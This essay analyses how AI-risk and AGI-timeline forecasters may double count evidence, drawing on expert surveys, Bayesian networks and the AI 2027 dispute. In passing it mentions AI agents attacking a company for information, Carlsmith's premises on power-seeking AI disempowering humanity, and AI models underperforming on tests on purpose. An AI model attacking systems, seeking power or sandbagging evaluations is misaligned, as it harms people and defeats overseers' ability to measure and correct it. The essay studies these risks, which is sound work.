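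Neither factor appears in the press accounts of the lecture, and "high risk" isn't a number, so a reader can't tell whether Christiano counted the development twice. He described the agents as attacking the company because they thought it might have useful information, and he warned that later agents might treat people as one more obstacle. That gives him a good defence, because the argument is about how AI systems pursue their goals and would still matter if AGI were known to be ten years away.

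Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has publicly changed his estimates of both AI timelines and catastrophe risk. Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024) reports that in December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%; he had earlier said 10%. He also said that progress had been much faster than he expected. The change in timeline could explain even a doubling of the risk if he had also come to think superhuman AI was twice as likely to arrive within the thirty years. If he had already been nearly sure it would arrive by then, a rise to 20% would need some other reason. He didn't say how high the risk would be if superhuman AI arrived, and because the new range includes the old figure, a reader can't even be certain that his estimate rose.

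Hinton would probably not defend the arithmetic. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess". That is a fair answer to the charge of double counting, since a gut feeling has no separate steps in which a development could be counted twice. It also gives readers a reason not to treat a change from 10% to 20% as a measurement.

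Hinton's timeline moved again in 2026, but his reported risk estimate did not. In August, *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reported that he found the July incidents "somewhat scary" and repeated the figure of 10 to 20%. In November, Hinton said he had been telling people AI might outsmart them within ten years, until he heard Christiano say it might happen within eighteen months. News reports still gave his old risk figure. If he accepted the new date, the shorter timeline would normally raise his risk estimate somewhat. But journalists may have copied a number from 2024, so the unchanged figure isn't good evidence that he reconsidered it and kept it.

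Hinton planned to pass Christiano's warning on to the leaders of the EU countries at a meeting in Dublin. 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, also says that Hinton had thought such risks were about ten years away until he learned of Christiano's forecasts, which makes his warning unusually easy to trace. A leader who read about the Hugging Face attack in July, then saw Christiano's lecture in the news and then listened to Hinton could feel that three sources agreed. But Hinton's warning about the eighteen months rests on Christiano's, and Christiano's main evidence was the attack. Both men add their judgement that the attack matters, and Hinton's trust in Christiano is some evidence, though weaker than a forecast he had reached separately.

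Falling estimates need the same scrutiny. *My AI vibes are shifting*, an online post, lists many changes in the AI outlook and whether each raises or lowers the danger. The author's p(doom) fell from 5% to 1%. One reader replied that it wasn't clear why the considerations added up to that. The list helps, but without the size of each effect or conditional risks, a reader can't check whether, for example, slower progress and more time for safety research both lowered the estimate.

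### Forecasts with a common source

Tracing sources matters most for timelines, because a small group of forecasters read and cite one another. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that he had thought progress might be unusually fast, and it wasn't. He also saw a reason to raise his probability of automation by 2033, because a steady trend in AI capabilities had become more believable, but he didn't think this outweighed the disappointing progress.

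Kokotajlo's median date moved to the end of 2029 in the same month. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reproduces a message in which he said he had talked to Greenblatt the day before and broadly agreed with him, though his own numbers were somewhat different. The message shows readers that the two had compared notes, so the second forecast adds less evidence than it would if GPT-5 had disappointed them independently. It doesn't show that Kokotajlo copied Greenblatt's forecast, and he may have had his own reasons for the change.

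Several forecasters came to expect faster AI progress in 2026. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Ajeya Cotra wrote on 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that the software forecasts she had made in January already looked much too cautious.

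Cotra works at METR and states her forecasts in METR's unit, the "time horizon", which measures a task by how long it would take a human expert. Greenblatt uses it too. If METR's tasks made AI look better at programming than it really is, both forecasts could be wrong for the same reason. But people can share a unit and still look at different evidence, and these statements don't show that one release changed everyone's mind. The three revisions are probably worth more than one independent forecast and less than three, but a reader can't be much more precise than that.

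None of the three gives a risk estimate alongside the new dates, so the forecasters haven't double counted anything in these statements, but their readers still can. Someone who moved their own AGI date because of a new model, and then moved it again because Cotra or Greenblatt had reacted to the same model, would calculate risk from a timeline that was already too short. The essay *Have we already lost* (2026) presents faster timelines as one reason for doom and the weakness of AI companies' safety policies as another. A reader can use both because they are different facts, as long as the risk attached to weak policies doesn't already assume that AGI is near.

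A text that states its conditional risks is much easier to test. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers the first AI systems that people could no longer stop. Given current safety efforts, he thinks there is a 20% chance that they will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses its potential in some other way. Together these make a conditional risk of 44% (20% + 80% × 30%).

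Alexander also estimates that p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a really good safety team that has years to work than with a mediocre one that the company rushes. The 44% is an average over hurried and unhurried worlds, so the risk in the most hurried ones should be no higher than about 64%. If he raised his estimate to 70% and gave only the early arrival of a new model as the reason, then by his own numbers the date could not be the whole explanation.

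He adds that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. His median date for AGI is 2034. A reader who averaged that date with Lifland's as though they were independent would give Lifland's evidence nearly double weight, and the error would carry over into any risk estimate that depended on the date.

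## Do surveys show risk estimates rising more than timelines warrant?

A single published forecast rarely contains enough detail to show whether its author counted a release twice. If many forecasters make this mistake, surveys might show the group's risk estimates rising after an impressive release by more than its shorter timelines explain. The main repeated surveys show no clear rise of this kind, but they lack the questions needed to rule it out.

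### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It asks when they think there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It has also asked two questions about risk. In the outcome question, researchers assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the extinction question, they directly estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

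| Date of answers | Median date for HLMI | Median risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% (outcome question) |
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% (outcome question) |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 5% (both questions) |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 10% (extinction question) |

The HLMI dates and the 10% come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives 2060 instead of 2059 for the 2022 survey.

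Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast date became more than a decade earlier, while the median risk estimate stayed at 5%. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, which had nearly identical questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). If alarm at GPT-4 had led the typical researcher to double their odds of catastrophe, the median would have risen from 5% to at least 9.5%.

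A smaller double count could have gone unnoticed. The outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist, so an earlier date can raise the answer only by leaving less time to prepare. With the likelihood ratio of 1.16 from the worked example, a correct update raises a 5% estimate to 5.8%, and counting the release again raises it to 6.6%. If most people answer in round numbers such as 5% or 10%, neither change would affect the median.

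The next pair of surveys looks more suspicious, because from 2023 to 2024 the median answer to the extinction question doubled while the median date moved only five years. But the mean answer hardly changed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 researchers who answered the question in 2023, and Portfolio gives 18.3% for 2024. If every researcher had doubled their odds, the mean would have risen by at least 5.5 points, given how widely the 2023 answers were spread.

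A median can jump from 5% to 10% with little change in opinion when answers cluster at round numbers. Suppose 51% of people answer 5% or less one year and 49% do so the next, and everyone else answers 10% or more. The median goes from 5% to 10%, although the share answering 10% or more has grown by only two percentage points. The actual shift in the surveys may have been larger, but the median only just reached 10%. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the extinction question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

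The surveys also don't show how much the five-year shift should have added to the risk, because AI Impacts asked for an HLMI date and a risk but not how the risk depends on the date. At McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year, the shift would account for the whole five-point rise in the median. But that rate fits the earlier pair of surveys badly, since a twelve-year shift should then have added twelve points and the median did not move. In Lifland's table, the risk falls by five points between AGI in the 2030s and AGI in 2040–60, so a five-year shift would add less than two points, which is close to the rise in the mean.

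### Differences in wording and samples

Comparing answers to differently worded questions can create an apparent rise in risk estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a mean of 9% for the outcome question in the 2023 survey and 16.2% for the extinction question, although both medians were 5%. A reader who compared the 9% with the 18.3% from 2024 would think that the average risk had doubled, when most of the difference comes from the wording.

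The size of the change in timelines also depends on how the question is worded. AI Impacts also asks when machines could take over every occupation, and researchers give much later dates for this than for HLMI, though the two sound almost equivalent. In 2024 the median was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved about 13 years closer, while the date for occupations moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. Whether risk rose by more than timelines warrant would therefore depend on which date is used.

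The respondents also changed. The 2022 survey had 738 participants from two venues, and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six. For the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on. If these researchers are more or less worried than others, the median could move without anyone changing their mind.

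A separate study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), compared timelines from researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 and found no significant average change. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome nevertheless fell from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019. The 2019 figure includes people who weren't surveyed in 2016, so the drop may come from the difference in samples. Even so, the median moved by three points without any clear change in timelines, which makes the five-point rise in 2024 less striking.

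### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in rounds called waves. Two waves in spring 2026 covered timelines and catastrophic risk.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The report gives no earlier answers to the same question, so it doesn't show how far either date has moved.

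A few weeks later the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of people to die within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. With rapid progress, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. The overall figures come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

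| AI catastrophe by | With slow progress | Overall | With rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These conditional risks give future waves a baseline that the AI Impacts surveys lack. If a series of releases convinced an expert with the median answers that progress would be rapid, that expert should raise their estimate of the risk by 2100 from 5% to 10%, even without direct evidence of danger. An increase to 15% would have to come from direct evidence, a correction to the old conditional risks, or double counting. The comparison is only rough for the whole panel, because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

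The experts' written reasons also show how double counting could happen. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. The 10% therefore already includes the lack of time, and an expert who accepted the rapid scenario and then added a few points for the lack of time would be counting it twice.

The institute has not yet published a second round of answers to these risk questions. It has repeated a question about how much AI will matter by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are not evidence about risk estimates, because an important technology can be safe or dangerous.

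### Changes that group figures hide

The average change in answers about AI's importance hides larger changes in individual forecasts. The experts' average rose by only a fifth of a level, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level.

Medians can hide even more. Suppose five people put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%, and the two with the highest estimates mistakenly double their odds after a release. Their estimates rise to 33% and 57%, but the median stays at 5%. The mean rises from 13.6% to 19.7%, so a survey that also reported the mean would at least show a change.

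Reassuring evidence can also offset the effect of double counting. A researcher who started at 5% might have wrongly doubled the odds because GPT-4 was so capable, then halved them because human feedback controlled it better than expected. The estimate would still be 5%, when it should have fallen to about 2.6% before any adjustment for the timeline. The median could therefore stay the same even if many researchers made this mistake.

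Comparing people with one another doesn't settle the question either. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk estimated when AGI would arrive and the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in dates would account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

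Short timelines and high risk estimates could be strongly correlated even if everyone counted correctly. Anyone who thinks early AGI is more dangerous should give a higher risk if they expect it sooner. A general view, such as that intelligence is easy to build and hard to control, may also lead some people separately to short timelines and high risk estimates. A lack of correlation wouldn't show that forecasters had counted correctly either. If every forecaster wrongly added ten percentage points to their risk estimate for the same release, all the estimates would be too high, but the correlation would stay the same.

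### A study that could settle it

A decisive study would survey the same people shortly before and shortly after a major release. Each time, they would estimate how likely AGI is to arrive in each of several periods, the risk of a specified catastrophe by a fixed date if AGI arrives in each period, and the overall risk of that catastrophe by that date. Weighting a person's old conditional risks by their new timeline probabilities gives the overall risk that the change in timeline alone would justify. Any increase beyond that needs another explanation.

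A randomized experiment might provide direct evidence of double counting. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to see only the new model's scores on tests of ability, while the other half also saw how it behaved in safety tests. The first group would have little reason to change their conditional risks. If their overall estimates still rose well above what their new timelines implied, they would either be counting the model's abilities twice or correcting estimates they now considered too low. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking what the estimate should have been before the release, because a correction would apply to that date too.

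Asking for conditional risks could prevent double counting, since people in Schum and Martin's experiments were more consistent when they judged evidence in detail. Some participants should therefore give only an overall estimate after the release. Others should answer twice before it, to show how much estimates vary when nothing has happened. Another round two or three months later would test whether people count the release again once they have forgotten why their timeline changed.

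If the changes in people's estimates had a standard deviation of ten points, the study would need two groups of about 115 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 3.7 points, the size of the precise double count in the worked example. The institute's 264 returning panellists would be enough.

None of the surveys described here has this design, although such a study may exist elsewhere. The institute does something similar with language models. In the automated dashboard it launched in September 2026, four models forecast the top score on an index of AI capability six months ahead, then forecast the risk of catastrophe if the score is higher or lower than forecast. On 10 September, their median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47%. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimate rose by a factor of 1.42, to about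 0.67%. If the score reaches that level in March 2027 and the same models put the risk at 1%, the higher score alone will not explain the full increase, though other news from those six months might.

Kauk's study of language models provides little evidence about human forecasters. It put AI Impacts' extinction question to 241 models and found that newer models gave no higher estimates than older ones. The median estimate was 10%, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models may partly have been repeating what people had already published.

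## How do explicit models prevent it, and how can it return?

An explicit model is a written set of probabilities with a rule for combining them. It can prevent double counting because the forecaster enters an AI release in one place and calculates its effects from there. But the calculation is the same wherever the numbers came from. If one of them already reflects the release, or if the forecaster enters the release under two names, the model counts it twice without the answer looking any less exact.

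### A network with three parts

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depend directly on others and a table of conditional probabilities for each. Judea Pearl formalised these networks as a language for reasoning with probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that Bayesian networks are useful for AI risk because modellers have to state which events depend on which, and can update their estimates as results arrive from benchmarks, safety tests and incidents.

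Three quantities are enough to show how a network handles a release: the date of AGI, the release and catastrophe. To keep the arithmetic short, AGI comes either soon or late. One arrow runs from the date to the release, because a model this capable is more likely to appear now if AGI is near. Another runs from the date to catastrophe. There is no arrow between the release and catastrophe, which means that the date screens off the release. The tables need only five numbers, all invented:

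- AGI comes soon with probability 0.3.
- The release has probability 0.6 if AGI comes soon and 0.2 if it comes late.
- Catastrophe has probability 0.3 if AGI comes soon and 0.1 if it comes late.

Multiplying these gives the probability of every combination.

| AGI | Release | Catastrophe | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | Yes | Yes | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 5.4% |
| Soon | Yes | No | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 12.6% |
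| Soon | No | Yes | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 3.6% |
| Soon | No | No | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 8.4% |
| Late | Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 1.4% |
| Late | Yes | No | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 12.6% |
| Late | No | Yes | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 5.6% |
| Late | No | No | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 50.4% |

The four rows with a catastrophe add up to 16%, which is the risk before the release. When the model comes out, the forecaster deletes the four rows in which it doesn't. The remaining rows add up to 32%, and the ones with a catastrophe add up to 6.8%. Dividing 6.8 by 32 gives a new risk of 21.25%. The same step raises the probability that AGI comes soon from 30% to 56.25%.

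If the forecaster enters the release again a month later, no rows without the release are left to delete, so the risk stays at 21.25%.

Multiplying the odds has no such safeguard. The release had a 42.5% chance of appearing in the worlds with a catastrophe and a 30% chance in the others, so the likelihood ratio is 1.42. Applying that ratio once raises the risk from 16% to 21.25%, as in the table. Applying it again raises the risk to 27.7%, because the calculation includes no record of which evidence the forecaster has already used.

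### How message passing works

Eight rows are easy to handle, but each extra yes-or-no quantity doubles the number of rows, so thirty quantities would need more than a billion. Pearl developed a method that avoids the full table by having a program pass sets of numbers, called messages, along the arrows in both directions. The message from one quantity to a neighbour combines all the information at the first quantity except what came from that neighbour.

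In the three-part network, the calculation has these steps:

1. The message from the release to the date is 0.6 for "soon" and 0.2 for "late", the probabilities of the release in each case.
2. At the date, the program multiplies these by the starting probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The products are 0.18 and 0.14, or 56.25% and 43.75% after rescaling.
3. The message from the date to catastrophe contains those two percentages. Weighting the conditional risks of 30% and 10% by them gives 21.25%.
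4. The message from the date back to the release leaves out the 0.6 and 0.2, so it contains only the original 30% and 70%.

The last step keeps the program from sending evidence back to its source. If the program sent back 56.25% instead and multiplied by 0.6 and 0.2 again, the probability that AGI comes soon would rise to 79.4% and the risk to 25.9%. Forecasters make this mistake when they reconsider a release with their new AGI date in mind and treat the release as further support for that date.

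Soldiers standing in a line can count themselves by a similar rule. They pass one count from front to back and another from back to front, each soldier adding one before passing a count on. Any soldier can find the total by adding the number heard from the front, the number heard from behind, and one for themselves. If the soldiers mixed the two counts before passing them on, they would count some people twice.

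Leaving out the neighbour's own message prevents double counting only if the diagram has no loops. Suppose the pace of AI progress affects both the AGI date and the quality of safety work, and both of these affect the chance of catastrophe. News about progress then reaches the catastrophe estimate by two paths, and the simple method would count it twice because it treats the two messages as independent. The data incest between restaurant reviewers has the same structure. Programs usually solve this by grouping quantities and passing messages between the groups, which gives the exact answer but needs larger tables.

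### Carlsmith's six premises

A model can be useful without software. In 2021, Carlsmith published an estimate of existential risk from power-seeking AI. He built it from six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of advanced AI | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
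| Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| Their power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, the source of his 5% estimate. The last five multiply to 7.9%, the roughly 8% that he later found too low. On these numbers, a release that made the first premise certain could raise the estimate to at most 7.9%.

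The calculation showed Carlsmith that his 5%, his 65% and the fear he expected to feel were inconsistent, but it could not show which number was wrong. Someone who would put the risk at 20% once such systems were possible should say 13% today, since 65% of 20% is 13%. They can make that correction before any news arrives. If they notice the inconsistency only when a frightening model comes out, they may attribute the whole increase to the model.

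People can still double count with a list like this, because they have to estimate each later premise as though the earlier ones were true. Suppose someone thinks developers will probably find a good way to make AI safe, and therefore gives a low probability to the third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build. They must then estimate the fourth premise assuming that safe systems did turn out to be much harder to build. If they lower the fourth premise for the same reason as the third, they count that reason twice and underestimate the risk.

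The premises also don't distinguish 2030 from 2069, since both are before 2070. A release that moved the likely date from 2060 to 2035 might barely change the probability of the first premise while cutting the time for safety research by decades. The forecaster would have to account for that effect by adjusting the probabilities of the later premises. Lifland's table avoids this problem by giving a separate risk for each period.

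### Asking for the risk before the event

Forecasters can also write down how high they would put the risk if a particular event happened. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), written for the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a test of one way to collect such estimates. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network. It branches on whether each event happens, and every path ends in an estimate of the final risk, in this case human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

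The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each and asked which events would change their minds about the risk of extinction. They turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding whether each event had happened. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then around 20 minutes on each of a smaller set, estimating how likely each event was and how high the risk would be if it happened.

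The superforecasters' average estimate of the risk was 0.25%. Of the events that could happen by 2030, AI systems shutting many people out of ordinary life would raise that estimate most, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The estimate would then be 13.4 times as high, or about 3.4% for someone who started at 0.25%. A second group, experts who were already worried about AI, averaged 16.8%, and the same event would less than double their estimate. If such an event occurred and a superforecaster with those numbers jumped to 15%, anyone could see that the new estimate was far higher than the one written in advance for that event.

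The survey also checked whether each person's answers were consistent. The overall risk cannot be lower than the probability of the event multiplied by the risk if it happens. Someone who says 0.25% overall and 3.4% after the event must think the event has less than about a 7.5% chance. If they think the chance is 20%, they must raise the overall risk to at least 0.67% or lower the risk after the event. The survey asked people whose answers failed this check to revise them.

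Forecasts made for each event separately are not enough when more than one event might happen. One of the later events, in which AI causes large numbers of deaths and the response is ineffectual, would raise the superforecasters' risk estimate by a factor of 23.2. Multiplying 0.25% by both 13.4 and 23.2 gives 78%. That is almost certainly too high, because AI systems shutting people out of their bank accounts would already make later deaths more likely, so the first factor already includes part of the second. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked the superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of four important events.

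McCaslin and colleagues mainly tested whether interviews produce better questions. They measured how much the answer to each question would be expected to reduce a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction. On average, the interview questions that would be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Even the most informative question would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty. These figures are rough because there were only eight participants and the probabilities were so small. They also don't show whether writing down a conditional risk prevents double counting, because that depends on what people do after the event. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the questions begin to be settled in 2030.

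### A network for cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, use Bayesian networks to estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They expect that the method could be adapted to loss of control over AI, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

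Experts estimate most of these quantities for about five levels of AI ability. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a piece of malware if a certain programming task were the hardest its AI model could do. When a company releases a new model, the model's benchmark score shows which level applies, and the network calculates the risk from the estimates for that level. The experts do not need to reassess how alarming the new model is.

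Murray and colleagues also have rules that prevent double counting inside the network. One is to leave out any step that could fail only for a reason already covered by an earlier step. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of breaking into a computer system, and that figure already allows for security software catching the attack. Adding a step called "avoid the security software", with a 70% chance, would count the software's effect twice, lowering the total to 42% and understating the risk.

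Another rule covers attacks that share a step. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting into a network and can then try two independent ways of stealing data, each with a 40% chance of working. At least one of them works 64% of the time, so the overall chance is half that, or 32%. Treating the two as separate attacks, each with a 20% chance, gives 36%, because it allows the attacker two independent chances to get in. Murray and colleagues count the shared step once. When several steps depend on the attacker's skill, they can add skill to the risk model as a common cause.

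To check their reviewing process, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the explanations for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, and it didn't test whether he could spot a missing connection between two numbers.

### How double counting gets back in

The protection fails most simply when the forecaster builds the model too late. Suppose the person with the three-part network first writes it down a week after the release. They give 56% as the starting probability that AGI comes soon, because that is what they believe after seeing the release. They then enter the release as evidence, and the network raises the probability to about 79% and the risk to 25.9%. Message passing prevents double counting inside the network, but here the forecaster had already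 counted the release in the starting probability.

A forecaster can also count the release again when setting the conditional risks. Someone still alarmed by the new model might write 40% and 15% instead of 30% and 10%. With the correct starting probabilities for the date, the network then gives a risk of 29.1% instead of 21.25%. Unless the model had shown some new danger, this counts its abilities twice, once in the date and once in the conditional risks. Published figures need the same care, because a survey of conditional risks from spring 2026 already reflects what its participants knew by then.

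The same result can also appear in the network under two names. Suppose the forecaster adds a box for "record benchmark score" beside the box for the release, with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, although the new model set the record. Without an arrow between them, the boxes count as independent evidence about the date, and the risk again comes out at 25.9%. If the forecaster draws an arrow from the release to the score, they have to estimate how likely the record was given that the model had been released. If that probability is 90% when AGI is near and 80% when it is not, the score adds only a little evidence, and the risk is 21.8%.

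Expert forecasts cause a similar problem because they look like data. If an expert moves their AGI date closer after seeing the release, and the forecaster adds this as a third independent box with the same probabilities, the risk rises to 28.4%. The expert's change may still reflect new information, such as experience of using the model. Suppose that, given the release and its score, the expert would make this change 70% of the time if AGI is near and 50% of the time if it is not. The risk is then 23.4%. If the expert would be equally likely to make the change in both cases, the forecast adds no evidence.

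Combining several experts' estimates does not solve this. In each run of their simulation, Murray and colleagues take all the estimates from one expert, so someone who is pessimistic about one step remains pessimistic about the others. This keeps each expert's views together, but if the same incident has influenced every expert, it still affects every run.

### Missing arrows

All these mistakes involve a connection that the network leaves out. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) warn about missing connections in their own model, which estimates the probability that an AI system or an animal is conscious. The model uses 206 indicators, such as whether a system has an internal representation of itself, to estimate whether the system has more general features, and then uses those features to estimate whether it is conscious.

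The model assumes that indicators of the same feature are independent once we know whether the system has that feature. Shiller and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, because many abilities have a common cause, and say it risks double counting. They mention Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on one news agency would be better evidence than two copies, but not as good as two newspapers with their own reporters.

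They think the model's structure limits the damage from double counting, because related indicators affect the result only through the feature they share, which in the three-part network is the AGI date. Adding more copies of the release can only make the forecaster more certain that AGI is near, so the risk cannot rise above 30%. Multiplying the odds of catastrophe directly has no such limit. The limit also makes the mistake harder to notice, because 28.4% is a believable answer for someone who said 30% and 10%.

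Another assumption in the consciousness model could have the opposite effect. If experts are 80% sure that a system has one indicator and 90% sure that it has another, each simulation draws the two independently. The simulations therefore produce too few cases in which a system has both indicators or neither, which can make the evidence look weaker than it is. For language models from 2024, the evidence lowers the probability of consciousness from a starting value of 17% to 8%. This drop may be too large if related indicators count too often, or too small because the indicators are drawn independently. The size of each effect is unknown. Shiller and colleagues advise against taking the 8% literally, mainly because it depends so much on the starting value.

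Missing arrows can also make a risk look too small. Murray and colleagues say their network does not connect the number of attackers with the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. Suppose there is an even chance of facing 10 attackers who each succeed 10% of the time or 30 who each succeed 30% of the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 5, the average of 1 and 9. Averaging the two quantities separately gives 20 attackers with a 20% success rate, or only 4 successful attacks. A bigger problem would arise if AI models did badly on tests on purpose, because every benchmark score would then be too low, and so would every estimate that depended on one.

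Modellers leave out arrows because each one requires more numbers. In the three-part network, catastrophe needs two conditional probabilities, and adding an arrow from the release would raise that to four. A quantity that depends on ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them. Jackson and colleagues list the computation required and the difficulty of getting reliable numbers from experts as limits on the use of Bayesian networks.

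### The dispute over AI 2027

Double counting can also occur inside a timeline, before anyone calculates a risk. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario for the next few years of AI development, and a model of when AI would match the best programmer at a leading AI company while being much faster and cheaper. One version of the model extrapolated the growth in METR's time horizons. In that version, growth could speed up because each doubling of the time horizon might be easier than the last, and because AI systems might help researchers work faster.

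The first of these has a large effect. It had a 45% chance in the model, and in that case each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. Because the doublings keep getting shorter, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

Peter Johnson, who had examined the model's code, argued that it risked counting the same evidence twice. METR's time horizons had recently begun to grow faster, and people could cite this as evidence either that AI was speeding up research or that doublings were getting easier. But the model already assumed that AI was speeding up research. Johnson said that if that was true, it could explain the faster growth by itself, so the faster growth was no longer a reason to think that doublings were also getting easier. He added that data from the research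 group Epoch AI did not show research progress accelerating in the first place.

An invented example shows why the two mechanisms have to share the evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is already speeding up research and, independently, a 30% chance that doublings get easier. Suppose also that the speed-up had a 90% chance of appearing if at least one of these is real and a 20% chance if neither is. Seeing the speed-up raises the probability of each mechanism to 48%. Someone who still treated the two as independent would put the chance that both are real at 23%, when the correct figure is 15%. If they became certain that AI was already speeding up research, the probability that doublings get easier should fall back to 30%.

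Lifland replied that the two mechanisms were different and that both belonged in the model. Time horizons could grow faster and faster even if AI gave researchers no help, and he thought there was already some evidence that they might. The team also said it had formed its views and mostly finished writing AI 2027 before METR published its graph.

In a later post, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project gave two reasons, independent of the speed-up, to expect doublings to get easier. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the doublings would have to get faster at some point. The project also argued that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones. An AI that can manage a project lasting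 1,000 years has probably learned most of what it needs for one lasting 2,000. The project now thinks 45% was too low.

Lifland is right that a model can include both mechanisms, and Johnson is right that one speed-up cannot fully support each of them. Whether the model counted the speed-up twice depends on where the 45% came from. If the figure came from general arguments like those in the later post, the model did not count the speed-up twice. If some of it came from METR's recent data, that part should have been smaller in a model that already included AI speeding up research. The team's point about timing is only a partial defence, because people can form a view before seeing a graph and still use the graph when they choose numbers for a model.

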